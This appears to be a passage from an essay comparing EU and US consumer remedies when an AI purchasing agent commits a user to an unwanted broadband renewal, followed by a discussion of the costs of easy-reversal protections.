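Suppose the internet contract has a worse renewal clause than before. The agent signs on 1 January 2027 at $45 a month. A year later, the contract renews for two more years at $61 a month. This commits the user to $1,464, which is $264 more than their limit of $50 a month allows. The table compares what users in the EU and the US could do, assuming the same prices in euros and a contract that passes the usual tests of notice and assent.

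| When the user notices | In the EU | In most US states |
|---|---|---|
| By 15 January 2027 | Can withdraw and pay for the days used | Depends on the provider's cancellation policy |
| Later in 2027, before the notice deadline | Can stop the renewal | Can stop the renewal |
| 1 February 2028 | Can leave with at most one month's notice | Has to stay until the end of 2029 or pay any fee for leaving early |

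The last row differs because EU telecoms law requires the provider to warn customers before an automatic renewal and lets them leave afterwards without penalty. A user who gives notice on 1 February pays for January and February, which is €22 over the limit. Both users gave the same instruction and approved the same payment, so the difference can't be due to better consent.

The American user has a few arguments left. A 2010 federal law requires online sellers to disclose renewal terms clearly and get express informed consent before charging. But whether an agent's click counts as consent is untested, and the law is enforced by regulators rather than by individual customers. Section 10 of UETA is unlikely to help with the agent's mistake, and the user has already benefited from the connection. A card dispute might recover a payment or two, but the bank can say that the user gave the agent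 the card, and the provider could still demand the money.

The only party left to pursue is the agent's provider. The user would have to show that a reasonable agent would have mentioned the renewal, and then overcome terms that probably disclaim responsibility for purchases. Unless the provider refunds the $264 to keep a customer, the American user will most likely pay it.

### What these protections cost

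A user with a right to withdraw still can't take back an address that an agent has sent to ten broadband providers, or return a flight after landing. Compensation and limits on how firms use data reduce the harm but don't undo it. It is therefore still worthwhile for agents to ask users before taking such actions. If users could reverse routine purchases, they would have more attention for these questions.

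Easy reversal also costs sellers money, which they recover through prices. Suppose each cancelled broadband contract wastes $30 of set-up work, and one contract in twenty hides $132 of unwelcome charges. If only the customers with bad contracts cancel, the average cost is $1.50 per contract and the average saving is $6.60. If 22% of all customers cancel, the cost rises to $6.60 and equals the saving. Agents could easily push the rate that high by signing up for three plans and keeping one. Charging customers for the service they used before cancelling discourages some of this, and a set-up fee for people who cancel repeatedly would discourage more. Honest customers would still pay slightly more, as they do for any insurance.

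People who know they can get their money back may take less care in choosing an agent or setting its limits. The effect on individual approvals is smaller because users take less care over them to begin with, as Anthropic's test with a planted command suggests. The law can also encourage care by leaving users with a small share of the loss. Regulation E's caps on customer losses do this, and they usefully rise when a customer is slow to report a problem. If users bore all the losses, however, an agent's provider might stop fixing faults.

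Fixed rules can stop people from making agreements they would have been happy with. Someone might accept a two-year lock-in for a lower price, and a ban on all long contracts would prevent that bargain. The EU's narrower broadband rule lets providers sell contracts of up to two years, but doesn't let a customer's silence at the end of one commit them to another. A customer who wants two more years can still sign up for them. Rules against data sales or arbitration clauses leave less room for choice, and some people would lose a discount they preferred. That loss is easier to justify for terms that hardly anyone reads, because very few people could be said to have chosen the discount.
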